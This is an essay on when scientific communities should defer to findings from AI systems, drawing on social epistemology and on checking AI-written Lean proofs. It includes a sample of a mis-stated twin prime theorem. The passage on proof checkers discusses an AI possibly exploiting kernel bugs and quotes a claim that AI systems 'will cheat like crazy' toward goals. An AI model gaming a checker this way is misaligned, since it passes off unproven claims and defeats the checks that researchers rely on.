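# When a Research Community Should Defer to Findings Produced by AI Systems

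## What it means for scientists to defer to a source

Scientists take most of what they know from other people. A chemist uses a measured constant without measuring it again, and a biologist relies on a statistical method whose proof she has never read. Philosophers call this deference, which means accepting a claim because a source asserts it, without having checked it oneself. The question of when deference is reasonable belongs to social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people acquire knowledge through others. The sources studied in this field have mostly been human, but AI systems now produce findings too. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes that one conference, Agents4Science, invites research in which AI systems are the primary contributors. A research community that receives such a finding has to decide whether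 its usual reasons for believing a colleague also apply to an AI system.

### Why nobody checks everything

*Epistemic Dependence*, by the philosopher Hardwig (1985), argues for deference using the example of a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. The paper reported how often a beam of high-energy photons produces charmed particles, which decay almost at once. The team spent about 50 person-years on equipment and improvements to the Stanford accelerator, and some 50 physicists then spent perhaps 50 more person-years collecting data. Five groups in different regions went through more than two million photographs and measured 300,000 interesting events to isolate 47 that involved charm.

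No single author could vouch for all of this work, and many would not know how the team had arrived at a given number. All 99 were experimentalists, so none of them could have made the revisions to theory that the result might require, and most theorists could not have run the experiment. A sceptic working alone could not have usefully reproduced the result, because it would have been obsolete long before one person could finish. William Bugg, one of the authors, expected another group to have a considerably better technique within three years.

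On Hardwig's account, when B defers to A about a claim, B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe it. B's reasons concern A's training and whether she carried out the necessary inquiry, and are not evidence for the claim itself. Learning that A has good reasons does not strengthen the case for the claim, and a chain of such appeals must end with a person who holds the evidence. If the last link is an AI system whose output nobody has checked, it is unclear whether the chain ends in evidence.

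### Authority and acceptance

It makes sense to defer to an epistemic authority, a source in a substantially better position than oneself to find the truth in a given domain. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, gives a fuller, relational definition. A source A is an authority for a person S, in a domain D, at a time t and relative to an epistemic good G, if S correctly believes that A is able and prepared to help S attain G, and A has this ability because it is in a substantially better epistemic position in D than S.

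- *For S.* A grandmother can be an authority for her grandchild on how fish breathe without being much of a zoologist. Expertise is different, since on most accounts an expert must pass an absolute threshold of knowledge.
- *In D.* A virologist's authority on viruses does not extend to plumbing.
- *At t.* A doctor whose advice was always sound may one day prescribe 4,000 pills a day. Her patients should stop deferring to her that day.
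- *Relative to G.* One source may be better for getting true answers and another for gaining understanding.
- *Truly believes.* S must recognise the authority, and S must be right. A charlatan with devoted followers fails this clause, as does a genius whom nobody has noticed.
- *Able and prepared to help.* A specialist who cannot or will not answer S's question is no authority for S, however much she knows.
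- *Substantially better.* If A is right 80% of the time and S 78%, the gap is too small.

Jäger was thinking mainly of people, and whether an AI system can satisfy the definition is a separate dispute. Another dispute is how far deference should go, that is, whether an authority's verdict should replace one's own reasons (preemption) or be weighed alongside them (the total evidence view).

Deference is an individual act, distinct from acceptance, which is a community's decision to let its members build on a finding without rechecking it. A physicist may believe a result that her field has not accepted, or use an accepted one that she privately doubts.

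Accepting a finding requires a higher standard than believing it because other researchers build on what is accepted. Hardwig describes a chain of five researchers. A establishes m, and B establishes n. C takes m on A's word and works out that m implies o. D takes n from B and o from C, and sees that together they imply p. E learns p from D. Hardwig asked who in this chain knows that p, and left readers to choose between saying that people can know things secondhand and saying that only the group knows. The chain also transmits mistakes. If A was wrong about m, o and p lose their support even though C and D reasoned correctly, and E, who dealt only with D, sees no sign of the error.

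Hardwig observes that scientists repeat one another's experiments only when the experiment is important and something about it seems fishy. An error that looks normal can therefore stay in circulation for a long time. He thinks the exposure of a fraudulent researcher horrifies colleagues because they realise how much of their own work rests on work they never verified. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* predicts, but does not measure, that autonomous systems will generate candidate findings far faster than peer review can absorb them, and that more false positives could enter the literature as a result.

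### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

Hardwig came to describe a layperson's trust in an expert as blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought this too pessimistic, because a novice who lacks an expert's reasons may still have her own reasons to think they are good. He imagined a novice listening to two experts who contradict each other and listed five kinds of evidence she could use, without claiming that the list is complete.

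She can listen to their *arguments*. If she can see that the premises are true and support the conclusion, she has direct justification, and it no longer matters who is speaking. Usually she cannot, because most of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that she is in no position to tell whether they are true. She can still notice that one expert rebuts every point while the other leaves points unanswered, and infer that the first knows more. This indirect justification rests on the expert's apparent command of the subject, which is easy to fake, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses respond quickly and smoothly whether or not they are right.

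She can count how many *other experts agree*. Agreement is evidence for a hypothesis H only so far as the experts reached it by different routes. Write X for "the first expert believes H" and Y for "the second expert believes H". Their joint testimony multiplies the odds on H by

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}$$

Suppose an expert endorses 80% of the true hypotheses in her field and 20% of the false ones. Her endorsement of a hypothesis multiplies the odds that it is true by 4. If a second expert who is just as good and worked independently also endorses it, the odds are multiplied by 4 again, for a total factor of 16. A follower who repeats whatever the first expert says would have repeated her endorsement whether or not the hypothesis was true, so the total factor stays at 4. Someone who goes along with her 40% of the time, regardless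 of whether she is right, also adds nothing, so a thousand endorsements may provide no more evidence than one. A second endorsement adds support only if the second expert would have been less likely to agree with the first if the hypothesis were false.

*Appraisals by third parties* include degrees, positions and ratings. They are evidence that established people in a field judged the expert to have mastered its methods and basic facts. Goldman treats them as another form of agreement, with the same weakness. If the certifiers share a mistake, their appraisals will reflect it. His example is the mental health profession, where the psychologist Robyn Dawes found many credentials but little scientific support for the expertise they were supposed to certify.

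Evidence of *interests and biases* bears on whether an expert has a motive, perhaps one she is unaware of, to favour one answer. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This evidence misleads the novice when both rival experts have interests, and more so when a whole discipline shares one, because there is then no unbiased expert to compare them with. Hardwig adds that suspicions of bias matter less among peers, who can test a colleague's arguments and will discover her bias. Motives therefore deserve the most scrutiny where checking is weakest.

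Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence. An ordinary person in 2000 could not say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to tell. When somebody repeatedly gives answers that novices cannot work out at the time but can later confirm, luck is a poor explanation, particularly if the questions had thousands of possible answers. The record is then evidence that the person's method works, even for people who do not know what the method is. But track records can be hard to get. A juror, for example, cannot look up an expert witness's past accuracy. A good record may also come from questions unlike the one at hand.

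Unlike Goldman's novice, who has no usable opinions in the field, scientists evaluating a colleague normally have their own. The philosopher Philip Kitcher, whose work Goldman discusses, says they calibrate the colleague by comparing her claims with what they already believe, or with the claims of others they have calibrated before. A later critique, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, distinguishes deciding whom to believe by judging the issue oneself from doing so by judging the people who testify, and finds the first extremely unpromising for a novice. A research community can often do both. But when none of its members can follow a finding, even the specialists can't judge the issue themselves and are in the same position as novices.

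### Where an AI source departs from a human colleague

All five criteria lean on background facts about people, and four features of current AI systems upset those facts.

*Uneven competence.* *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) defines jagged competence as strong performance combined with failures on particular inputs. The related phrase "jagged intelligence" goes back to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. A model can answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to another that looks almost the same. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) explains that a high average conceals such failures. People have gaps too, but their colleagues can usually guess where. With AI, such guesses can be badly wrong. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96.1% on 85 visual problems, such as counting faces or separate regions in an image.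 GPT-5.5, the best of six leading models, solved 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5, which does very well on tests of reasoning and coding, solved 3.5%. The sample is small and newer models may close the gap, but it would have been hard to predict from the coding scores.

This weakens both track records and third-party appraisals. An employer can infer from a physics degree that someone has many skills the examiners never tested, because those skills tend to occur together in people. We can generalise much less from an AI system's benchmark score. Task length matters too. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) discusses the philosopher Toby Ord's observation that AI results on coding tasks fit a constant risk of failure per step. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability $p^n$. At 99% per step, a system completes about 90% of ten-step tasks and 37% of hundred-step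 tasks. A system with a fine record on short problems may therefore do poorly on long problems of the same kind.

A scientist's reputation follows her for decades because she remains roughly the same thinker, but AI models are replaced by new versions. The comparison in *An Exam for Active Observers* alone covers three Claude models: Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. A track record applies only to the version that earned it, and so does any third-party appraisal. In Jäger's terms, the clause about time has to name a version. A new version may well be better on average, but because competence is jagged, that doesn't guarantee it will be better on the kind of question for which the community relied on the old one. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) propose verifiable credentials that state which model version an AI agent runs on, together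 with public logs of significant updates. Without such measures, a community may not know that the model it tested has been replaced.

An AI system's reasoning may not be open to inspection. Human experts also leave much unexplained, but as Lange (2025) points out in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, they work within a shared framework that lets others partly reconstruct their reasons. They also hesitate or express doubt when they are out of their depth. Many AI systems provide neither the shared framework nor the signs of doubt. This doesn't weaken direct argument. If a system produces a proof that mathematicians can check line by line, how it found the proof doesn't affect whether the proof is correct. But it does weaken indirect argument, because fluency comes easily to language models, and Marchal and colleagues report that models tend to be overconfident and often misjudge the limits of what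 they know. Displaying the intermediate steps may not solve the problem, because according to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), the display itself encourages users to see the system as a superior thinker and defer to it.

Opacity also weakens the evidence from agreement. Under Goldman's formula, a second source adds weight only if there is reason to think it reached its conclusion partly independently of the first. When two AI systems agree and nobody can inspect how either reached its conclusion, a community cannot tell whether one independently confirms the other.

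Part of a human expert's credibility comes from institutions that reward truthfulness and penalise dishonesty, but an AI system has no personal stake in being right. It cannot lose a job or a professional licence (*The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, 2026), and it stakes no reputation on its claims (*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, 2026). Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, counts an agent as accountable to a forum if the forum can demand information from it, discuss that information with it and impose sanctions. In Kun's view, much of today's AI is not accountable in this sense.

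The use of AI systems affects Goldman's criterion of interests in two ways. Lange sees it as an attraction of AI systems that they are free from social and economic pressure, which could reduce conflicts of interest. Yet the people behind a system do face such pressure. A developer may profit when others believe its system's discoveries, and may also know of a systematic weakness that users cannot see. The community therefore has to ask about the interests of everyone involved, from the suppliers of training data to the laboratory that announces the result, and find someone among them who will answer for the result. With a human colleague, the person whose interests need checking is usually also the one who answers for the result.

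### The order of judgement

A community can take these difficulties in an order that lets early answers save later work. It first settles what kind of source the system is, since that determines which criteria apply. Next, if specialists can check the finding directly, they do not have to trust the source, and most of Goldman's list becomes unnecessary. For whatever they cannot check, they measure how often this version of the system has been right on similar questions. Interpreting that figure requires facts that only the system's developer and users have, so they ask for disclosure. They then look for errors that the system may share with the people or systems that agree with it, and for the interests of those who built and funded it. They can weigh the finding against the opinion of human experts and the consequences of being wrong only after these steps. If the community accepts the finding,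 it records whether anyone understands the result or whether its members have only verified it. It also continues to monitor the result, because by then other people are building on it.

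## Deciding what kind of source an AI system is

Researchers check different kinds of source in different ways. They calibrate an instrument, for example by putting a thermometer in melting ice to see whether it reads zero. They question an expert, who can explain her reasons and say where her knowledge ends. They question a colleague too, but they also hold her accountable, so if she invented her data, she owes them an explanation and may lose her job. A community that misclassifies an AI system will run the wrong checks. It may treat a language model as a colleague and count on its honesty, even though the model loses nothing by being wrong. Or it may treat the model as a thermometer and assume that good results in one setting will carry over to the next.

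The classification also determines whether the community can trust the system or only rely on it. We rely on something when we count on it to work, and we trust a source when we also treat it as answerable for what it says. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, uses the philosopher Annette Baier's test, by which someone we trust can betray us, whereas something we merely rely on can only disappoint us. A climber's partner betrays her if he lets go of the rope because he is bored, but the rope does not betray her if it snaps.

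### Authority, expertise and responsibility

Hauswald (2025) holds that a source's authority depends on its epistemic position, or how well placed it is to get at the truth. Some AI systems therefore qualify as authorities. This fits Jäger's relational definition. If a system predicts the shapes of proteins far better than a biochemist, it is better placed than she is on that question, regardless of how it works internally.

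Ferrario, Facchini and Termine argue in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) that accuracy does not make an AI system an expert. They draw on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge through the abilities of the knower. On their account, an expert must understand her field and exercise intellectual abilities, and AI systems do neither. They disagree with scholars who infer from a system's accuracy that people are obliged to rely on it, and they grant AI systems only a weak authority in certain contexts. But they think a person who has properly made a system part of her own work can form a hybrid agent with it, which can be both an expert and an authority.

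These positions conflict less than they seem to, because authority and expertise are different. According to *Expert Authority and Its Assessment*, the two concepts don't cover the same cases, and people can rely on experts without believing them on their authority. Under Jäger's clause about epistemic goods, a system that outputs accurate protein structures and nothing else may also be an authority for a biochemist who wants the right structure, but not for one who wants to understand why the protein folds that way.

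Mizrahi (2025) objects that nothing can be an authority unless it can take responsibility. But a seismologist who gained legal immunity for everything she says would still know more about earthquakes than her audience. Her audience would lose one reason to expect her to be careful, and one remedy if she isn't. That loss may matter little to an individual who has other evidence of her accuracy, but it matters more to a community deciding whether to accept her findings, because someone has to investigate complaints and correct the record. Mizrahi's objection is therefore weaker against deferring to an AI system than against accepting its findings with nobody responsible for them.

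### Why deep learning fits neither the instrument nor the expert

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that scientists' reasons for relying on instruments don't carry over to deep learning, the technique of training large neural networks on data. If so, calling AI systems instruments doesn't avoid these problems.

Some instruments work because a physical process connects them to what they measure. In a Geiger counter, radiation knocks an electron loose in a gas, and that electron knocks more loose until the charge is large enough to detect. Users don't need to understand the process. Galileo kept improving his telescopes even though astronomers in the seventeenth century could not explain how their lenses magnified. Once users have established the conditions under which such an instrument works, they can rely on the physical process. A trained network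 has no comparable link to the world. It is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output, and the computer only makes the calculation fast enough to be useful.

A computer simulation is also a calculation, but scientists know which principles it follows. They can say, for example, that a given step approximates an integral by a standard method, and they know when that method applies. They also know all the arithmetic in a neural network, but they can't say what general rules that arithmetic implements or where those rules stop holding.

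The network doesn't fit the model of a human expert either. Suppose a mathematician tells a physicist that a theorem is true. The physicist can't follow the proof, but she knows that the mathematician is well regarded and that reviewers have approved his work. This gives her good grounds for believing that a sound proof exists, but those grounds are enough only because somebody can examine the proof itself. Even if a network has reasons for its outputs, as Duede is willing to suppose, nobody can examine them. Interpretability tools estimate how an output would change if the input changed, and researchers must then infer what the network was responding to. Scientists don't have to evaluate a colleague's reasons by guessing them from how she would answer a different question.

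Duede also denies that past success is sufficient. Two networks with equal test scores can behave very differently in use, and unusual cases may be more common in the world than in the test data. He still thinks scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, through a new kind of justification in which they study the model itself by observation and experiment.

His argument applies best to systems that output a bare claim, such as a label or a predicted value. A language model can also write a proof or an analysis script, which specialists can examine directly. Researchers may therefore need to calibrate a system when it labels images and question the same system when it defends a conclusion. It makes more sense to classify each output than the system as a whole.

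Two recent papers disagree on the same issue. Boisseau (2026), in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, criticises the argument that laypeople may trust AI systems as blindly as they trust human experts, because those experts are also partly opaque to them. In a talk, *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, she also objects to describing these systems as "making decisions" or "issuing diagnoses". Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the analogy with human experts was meant to show only that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They add that "scientific instrument" and "expert" need not exclude each other. Žliobaitė (2026), in *AI in Science*, reaches a similar view by considering measurement. She describes AI systems as instruments that learn and that now draw inferences scientists used to draw, but she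 does not attribute strong agency to them.

If the categories do overlap, researchers have more to check. They need to measure a system's calibration even if it gives fluent reasons, and they can't ignore bad reasons just because it did well in tests.

### Whether science needs someone to trust

Koskinen asks what happens to the dependence that Hardwig described when part of the work comes from an opaque AI system. Her argument has five premises:

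1. Scientists in collaborations depend on work that they lack the expertise to check.
2. They can responsibly do so only if they have rational grounds to trust the people who did it. Competence isn't enough, because a competent colleague could still fabricate data, plagiarise, or make value judgements that the others would reject.
3. Only an agent who can take responsibility is a suitable object of this trust.
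4. When scientists use an instrument that they don't understand, they trust the people who do understand it and who answer for it, much as someone crossing a bridge trusts its engineers.
5. No human being can fully understand how many AI applications reach their results.

Koskinen concludes that nobody can take full, informed responsibility for how such an application works, so scientists have no one to trust. Her fifth premise uses the philosopher Paul Humphreys's idea of essential opacity. A process is essentially opaque to people if, given their nature, they could never know everything relevant about it. A spectrometer isn't essentially opaque to a student who doesn't know how it works, because the student can learn. Koskinen says these applications have become "quasi-agents": scientists depend on them as they previously depended only on people, but can't hold them responsible. She limits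 the argument to results that serve as justification. If a system merely suggests a hypothesis that researchers then test without it, its opacity does no harm.

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, points out that plenty of AI-based science uses transparent methods such as linear regression and decision trees. Where the methods are opaque, he agrees that science needs trust but thinks Koskinen demands too much by requiring the people who answer for a tool to understand its inner workings fully. He thinks they only need to be able to design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable, which developers can do.

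He supports this with two counterexamples. In one, parents are liable for the damage that their three-year-old does, although they often can't explain why he did it and his brain is more complex than any AI system. This shows that people can be liable for something without understanding it, but not that they can vouch for a claim. Koskinen's concern is vouching, and parents who pay for a broken window don't make their son's account of the accident more credible. She made much the same distinction in her 2024 reply, saying that developers can be morally, and sometimes legally, responsible for tools whose workings they can't vouch for.

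The other counterexample, that researchers don't have full insight into their own minds, is more damaging. If taking responsibility for a claim required complete understanding of the process behind it, no scientist could take responsibility for her own conclusions. Koskinen answers that scientists accept a claim because it has a public justification they can examine, not because of what went on in the claimant's head. With an opaque system, there may be no such justification to offer.

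This answer works for a theorem but less well for judgements by eye. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters describes a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She can point to the plaques she noticed, say that she trained on thousands of scans, and cite her accuracy so far, but she can't prove that nothing else influenced her. Peters argues that explanation tools can do something similar for an AI system by highlighting the features that seem to have mattered. Researchers can then mask those features and see whether the system's performance drops. He admits that no single tool is foolproof and that current ones may have a long way to go. Koskinen's contrast still holds to a degree, because scientists have had long practice in catching typical human errors and much less in catching a network's, but more testing can narrow that difference.

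Peters says verified reliability is not enough for trust, although Koskinen read him as saying it was. He thinks developers must also work with scientists on the design, have the relevant experts validate the system, keep monitoring it, and provide understandable explanations that are sufficiently faithful to how it works. He suggests that trust comes in degrees, so research using opaque AI may deserve somewhat less trust than research by people alone.

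Ortmann (2025), in *Of opaque oracles*, makes reliability the central requirement. His counterexample is AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. He argues that to rely on an opaque system, scientists need compelling empirical evidence that it is reliable in the given context, and trustworthy researchers who evaluated it properly, but they don't need to trust anyone to understand it. Zakharova goes further and counts AlphaFold's predictions as scientific knowledge if they are properly integrated into the collective work of science. In a separate exchange, Robertson (2025) takes a related position in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, defending the philosopher Baron's claim that a sound inductive basis can justify trust in unexplainable AI.

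Under Koskinen's fourth premise, scientists trust the people who understand the instrument. Ortmann's proposal still requires trust, but in the people who tested the instrument. The dispute is then about whether testing can substitute for understanding, which depends on the case. AlphaFold2 is a favourable case because laboratories can determine protein structures by experiment and compare them with the predictions. Testers can't make such a comparison where no independent answer exists.

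Even good tests cover only the conditions that someone thought to include. Koskinen describes a printed patch, designed by Tom Brown and colleagues, that makes image classifiers label almost any scene a toaster. To a person, the patch looks like a small psychedelic jumble. An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed this weakness, because its photographs don't contain the patch. Testers had to look for the failure specifically, though anyone who fully understood a classifier could have predicted it.

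The value judgements in Koskinen's second premise are a smaller obstacle. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. One classifier misses 50 of them and raises no false alarms. Another finds all 100 but also flags 50 healthy people. Both are 95% accurate, so the accuracy figure alone doesn't show which mistake was judged to be worse. If the testers report both kinds of error, others can see that judgement and dispute it without understanding the network. But these reports won't reveal a bias that nobody has measured, such as a higher error rate in one group of patients.

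### Who answers for an AI-produced analysis

Imagine that ten ecologists publish a paper on whether deer avoid a new road. They have thousands of photographs from automatic cameras, taken before and after the road opened. One of them, the analyst, gives the photographs to an AI system, which labels those that show deer, writes a script to compare the two periods, and reports a 16% decline. All ten sign the paper.

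The decline is not real. In both periods 1,000 photographs showed deer, but the deer near the road had become more active at night, and the system misses more of them in the dark.

| | Deer photographs by day | Deer photographs by night | Photographs the system labels as deer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the road | 800 | 200 | 760 + 120 = 880 |
| After the road | 400 | 600 | 380 + 360 = 740 |

The system finds 95% of the deer by day and 60% by night, so its count falls from 880 to 740 while the true number stays the same. The script contains no mistake, so reading it line by line would not have exposed the problem. The output also contains nothing obviously odd, such as a deer labeled "toaster".

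The system can't be held responsible for this error, even if it can generate an explanation when asked. The developer is responsible for what it knew about the product. If it had found that the system performed worse on photographs taken at night and concealed this, it bears much of the blame, but if it had published the figures, the ecologists should have read them. Either way, the developer didn't choose to use the system on these photographs or to draw a conclusion about deer.

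That leaves the authors, chiefly the analyst. The other nine trusted her, and she relied on the system. To answer for the analysis, she must be able to say which version she used, what she gave it and which photographs it left out. She must have kept the script and the labels so that others can repeat the work. She must be able to defend her choices, including how many missed deer she was willing to tolerate. And she must be able to notice when something goes wrong. Koskinen takes this last requirement from the philosophers Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard, who hold that a person can make an instrument part of her own thinking only if she would respond to a fault in it.

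Koskinen doubts that anyone using an opaque classifier can meet that requirement, because subtle errors will escape them. In this case the analyst could have met it without knowing how the network recognises a deer. If she had run 100 night photographs known to contain deer through the system, it would have missed about 40. She is at fault for not testing the system under the conditions of her own study, and her colleagues can identify and criticise that failure. This supports Peters and Ortmann. Koskinen's doubt still applies if the errors have a cause that no competent ecologist would have thought to test for. Then nobody was negligent, and answering for the result means investigating it, telling the people who used it, and correcting or withdrawing the paper.

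The nine co-authors don't have to repeat the analysis, but before signing they should know who will answer for it and whether that person tested the system on their data. Koskinen cites the philosopher Ronald Giere on the Hubble telescope, a huge arrangement of people and machines in which one can still usually tell who is doing a task badly. That is possible only when someone is responsible for each task. If all ten authors assume that another of them checked the system, nobody can vouch for the paper's main result.

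### Which criteria apply

A community can now match its demands to the output in front of it.

| Treat the output as coming from | When this fits | What researchers should demand in particular |
|---|---|---|
| An instrument | The output is a bare label, measurement or prediction | Calibration under the conditions of use, a stated range, and a list of known faults |
| An expert | The output includes reasons that specialists can examine | Reasons that hold up, replies to objections, and a clear statement of what remains uncertain |
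| A colleague | The source can take responsibility, which today means a person | Honesty, proper records, a duty to correct mistakes, and sanctions for misconduct |

When an AI system does work that a colleague used to do, a person has to meet the demands in the last row on its behalf. All three rows apply to an analysis like the ecologists'. The deer labels need calibration, the script and the argument need scrutiny, and the whole analysis needs a named author.

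Direct checks, track record, disclosure, independent agreement and interests matter however the community classifies an AI system. Someone must also have agreed to take responsibility for a finding before the community accepts it.

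## Checking the finding without trusting its source

Suppose somebody claims that 8,051 is the product of 83 and 97. Finding those factors by trying each prime in turn takes 23 divisions, but checking them takes one multiplication. Whoever does the multiplication has no reason to ask whether the factors came from a professor, a lucky guess or an AI system, because she isn't taking the claim on anyone's word. The same holds for any finding that is much easier to check than to produce. A community can use such findings from a source that has no track record, explains nothing about its methods and has a strong motive to mislead, as long as someone does the check.

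A researcher who checks a finding still has to trust the check. For a multiplication, that means trusting her own arithmetic, but for a long computer-checked proof, it means trusting several programs, a library of definitions, and the people who wrote and ran them. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician writing in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), says he believes claims that are verified in Lean, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". That fairly describes anyone who only hears that a proof has passed, but the authority is now a procedure that anyone with a computer can repeat, rather than the AI system. Mathematicians had also tested that procedure on thousands of other theorems before this one.

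### How a computer checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. Most work in Lean builds on Mathlib, a shared library of formalised mathematics. A community that wants to rely on a Lean proof has to look at five things.

It begins with the statement of the theorem. No program knows what a mathematician had in mind, so a person must compare the formal statement with the claim in ordinary language. Take the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeta function. For a complex number $s$ with real part above 1, the function is the sum $\zeta(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + \dots$, and mathematicians have a standard way of extending it to every other complex number except 1. Mathlib's formal version of the hypothesis amounts to this, for every complex number $s$:

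$$\text{if } \zeta(s) = 0,\ \ s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\} \text{ and } s \neq 1, \text{ then } \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The excluded even numbers are the already known "trivial" zeros of the Riemann zeta function. A reader can compare this line with a textbook to check that it doesn't state a different or weaker claim, as long as the symbols mean what they seem to mean.

That depends on the definitions. The condition $s \neq 1$ shows why they need care. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must return something for every input, so Mathlib assigns it an arbitrary-looking number there. The condition keeps this number from affecting the hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe the project that built this part of the library. They also proved known theorems from their definitions, including Dirichlet's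 theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions. This is good evidence, though not a guarantee, that the definitions are right, since a badly wrong definition would probably have made some of those proofs fail.

The next check is on the axioms, the assumptions that a proof may use without proving them. Lean allows an author to assume anything, so she could declare the Riemann hypothesis an axiom and then "prove" it in one line, or write the word "sorry" where a proof is missing. But Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs three. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. The second allows mathematicians to merge objects that they regard as equivalent, such as the fractions 1/2 and 2/4. The third lets them pick an element from any collection that isn't empty. If the list contains only these three, the proof uses no extra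 assumptions. The three could in principle contradict one another, but that would undermine much of ordinary mathematics as well as the AI-produced proof.

The kernel then checks the proof itself. *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Subramanian, 2026), describes the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms. The rest of the software and the AI system that wrote the proof may make mistakes, but the kernel should reject any faulty step. A bug in the kernel could still let a faulty proof through. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that people found very few serious kernel bugs for years, until AI models became good at finding them in 2026 and produced a short spike of discoveries.

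For this reason, mathematicians export the proof and run it through other kernels. A presentation by Lean (2026) lists kernels written in C++, Rust and Lean itself, and explains that disagreement between two kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. Breitner counts 36 checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection. The exported file is also safer to check because it contains only the proof and no code to run. Compiling a Lean project can run code hidden inside it, since Lean is a general-purpose programming language, and cr.yp.to's *Verifying leangoppa* (2023) warns that malicious code could spoil the verification or destroy files.

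But all 36 checkers are meant to implement the same logic, so a flaw in that logic could lead them all to accept the same false theorem. To rule this out, Breitner wanted a checker whose steps he could justify in ordinary set theory. His prototype interpreted each Lean expression $e$ as a set $[e]$. Whenever the program simplified $e$ to $e'$, it also had to prove that $[e] = [e']$, and whenever it concluded that $e$ had type $t$, it had to prove that $[e]$ was a member of $[t]$. This was too slow for practical use. He then created con-leche, which comes with a single proof, made once and for all, that it never accepts a false theorem. Each stage reduces the need for trust, but some remains because the proof about con-leche assumes that set theory is consistent, and somebody has to check that proof too.

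Breitner also considers whether an AI system might look for a bug in the kernel because exploiting one is easier than proving the theorem. He has not seen an agent attempt this unless asked to. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, is warier, and says in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that AI systems given a goal "will cheat like crazy" to achieve it. If he is right, the number of checkers matters less than whether the system could practise against them. A system that spends weeks trying to satisfy one kernel might stumble on its weaknesses, but it can't have fitted its proof to a checker it never ran.

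### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Suppose an AI system announces a proof of the twin prime conjecture, the conjecture that infinitely many pairs of primes, such as 11 and 13, differ by 2. Its file contains the following lines and then a short proof.

```lean
def IsPrime (n : ℕ) : Prop :=
  1 < n ∧ ∀ a b : ℕ, a * a = n → a = 1 ∨ b = 1

theorem twin_primes :
    ∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p > N, IsPrime p ∧ IsPrime (p + 2)
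```

The theorem looks like a correct statement of the twin prime conjecture: for any N, there is a prime p larger than N such that p + 2 is also prime. But the definition of "prime" has one wrong letter. A number n above 1 is prime if a × b = n is possible only when a or b is 1, but the file has a × a instead of a × b. Under the file's definition, every number above 1 that isn't a perfect square counts as "prime", so 6 and 8 are twin primes.

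The proof is now easy. Let m = N + 2 and p = m² + 1. Both p and p + 2 fall strictly between m² and the next square, m² + 2m + 1, so neither is a square. For N = 10 this gives 145 and 147, which are 5 × 29 and 3 × 49.

The file compiles, needs no unusual axioms, and will pass every kernel because its theorem is true, but that theorem isn't the twin prime conjecture. A careful reader might catch the wrong letter in five lines, but in a large library the definition could be thousands of files away from the theorem. The remedy is for somebody else to state the conjecture in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, so that "prime" has its usual meaning. A program then compares that statement, including all the definitions it depends on, with what the AI system's file proves, and in this case the comparison would fail immediately.

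Similar gaps occur in practice without any tampering. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard looked at 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026. He estimates that for around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and adds that OpenAI never claimed it did (quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer, 2026). One paper claims to settle a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is one of the paper's corollaries. Press releases can also claim more than the code proves. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a sharply critical blog post, argues that OpenAI announced the existence of a central theory in physics but proved only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the problem excludes.

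A Lean proof may also not match its accompanying paper. *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, in Hindustan Times, reports that a Cambridge team found such a mismatch with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. A community should therefore accept the statement the kernel checked, and treat the paper and the press release as separate claims.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and was the best-known open problem in mathematics. It limits how far the number of primes up to x can differ from a standard estimate, and hundreds of papers work out what would follow if it were true. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, posted a four-page note saying he believed he had found a proof while working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

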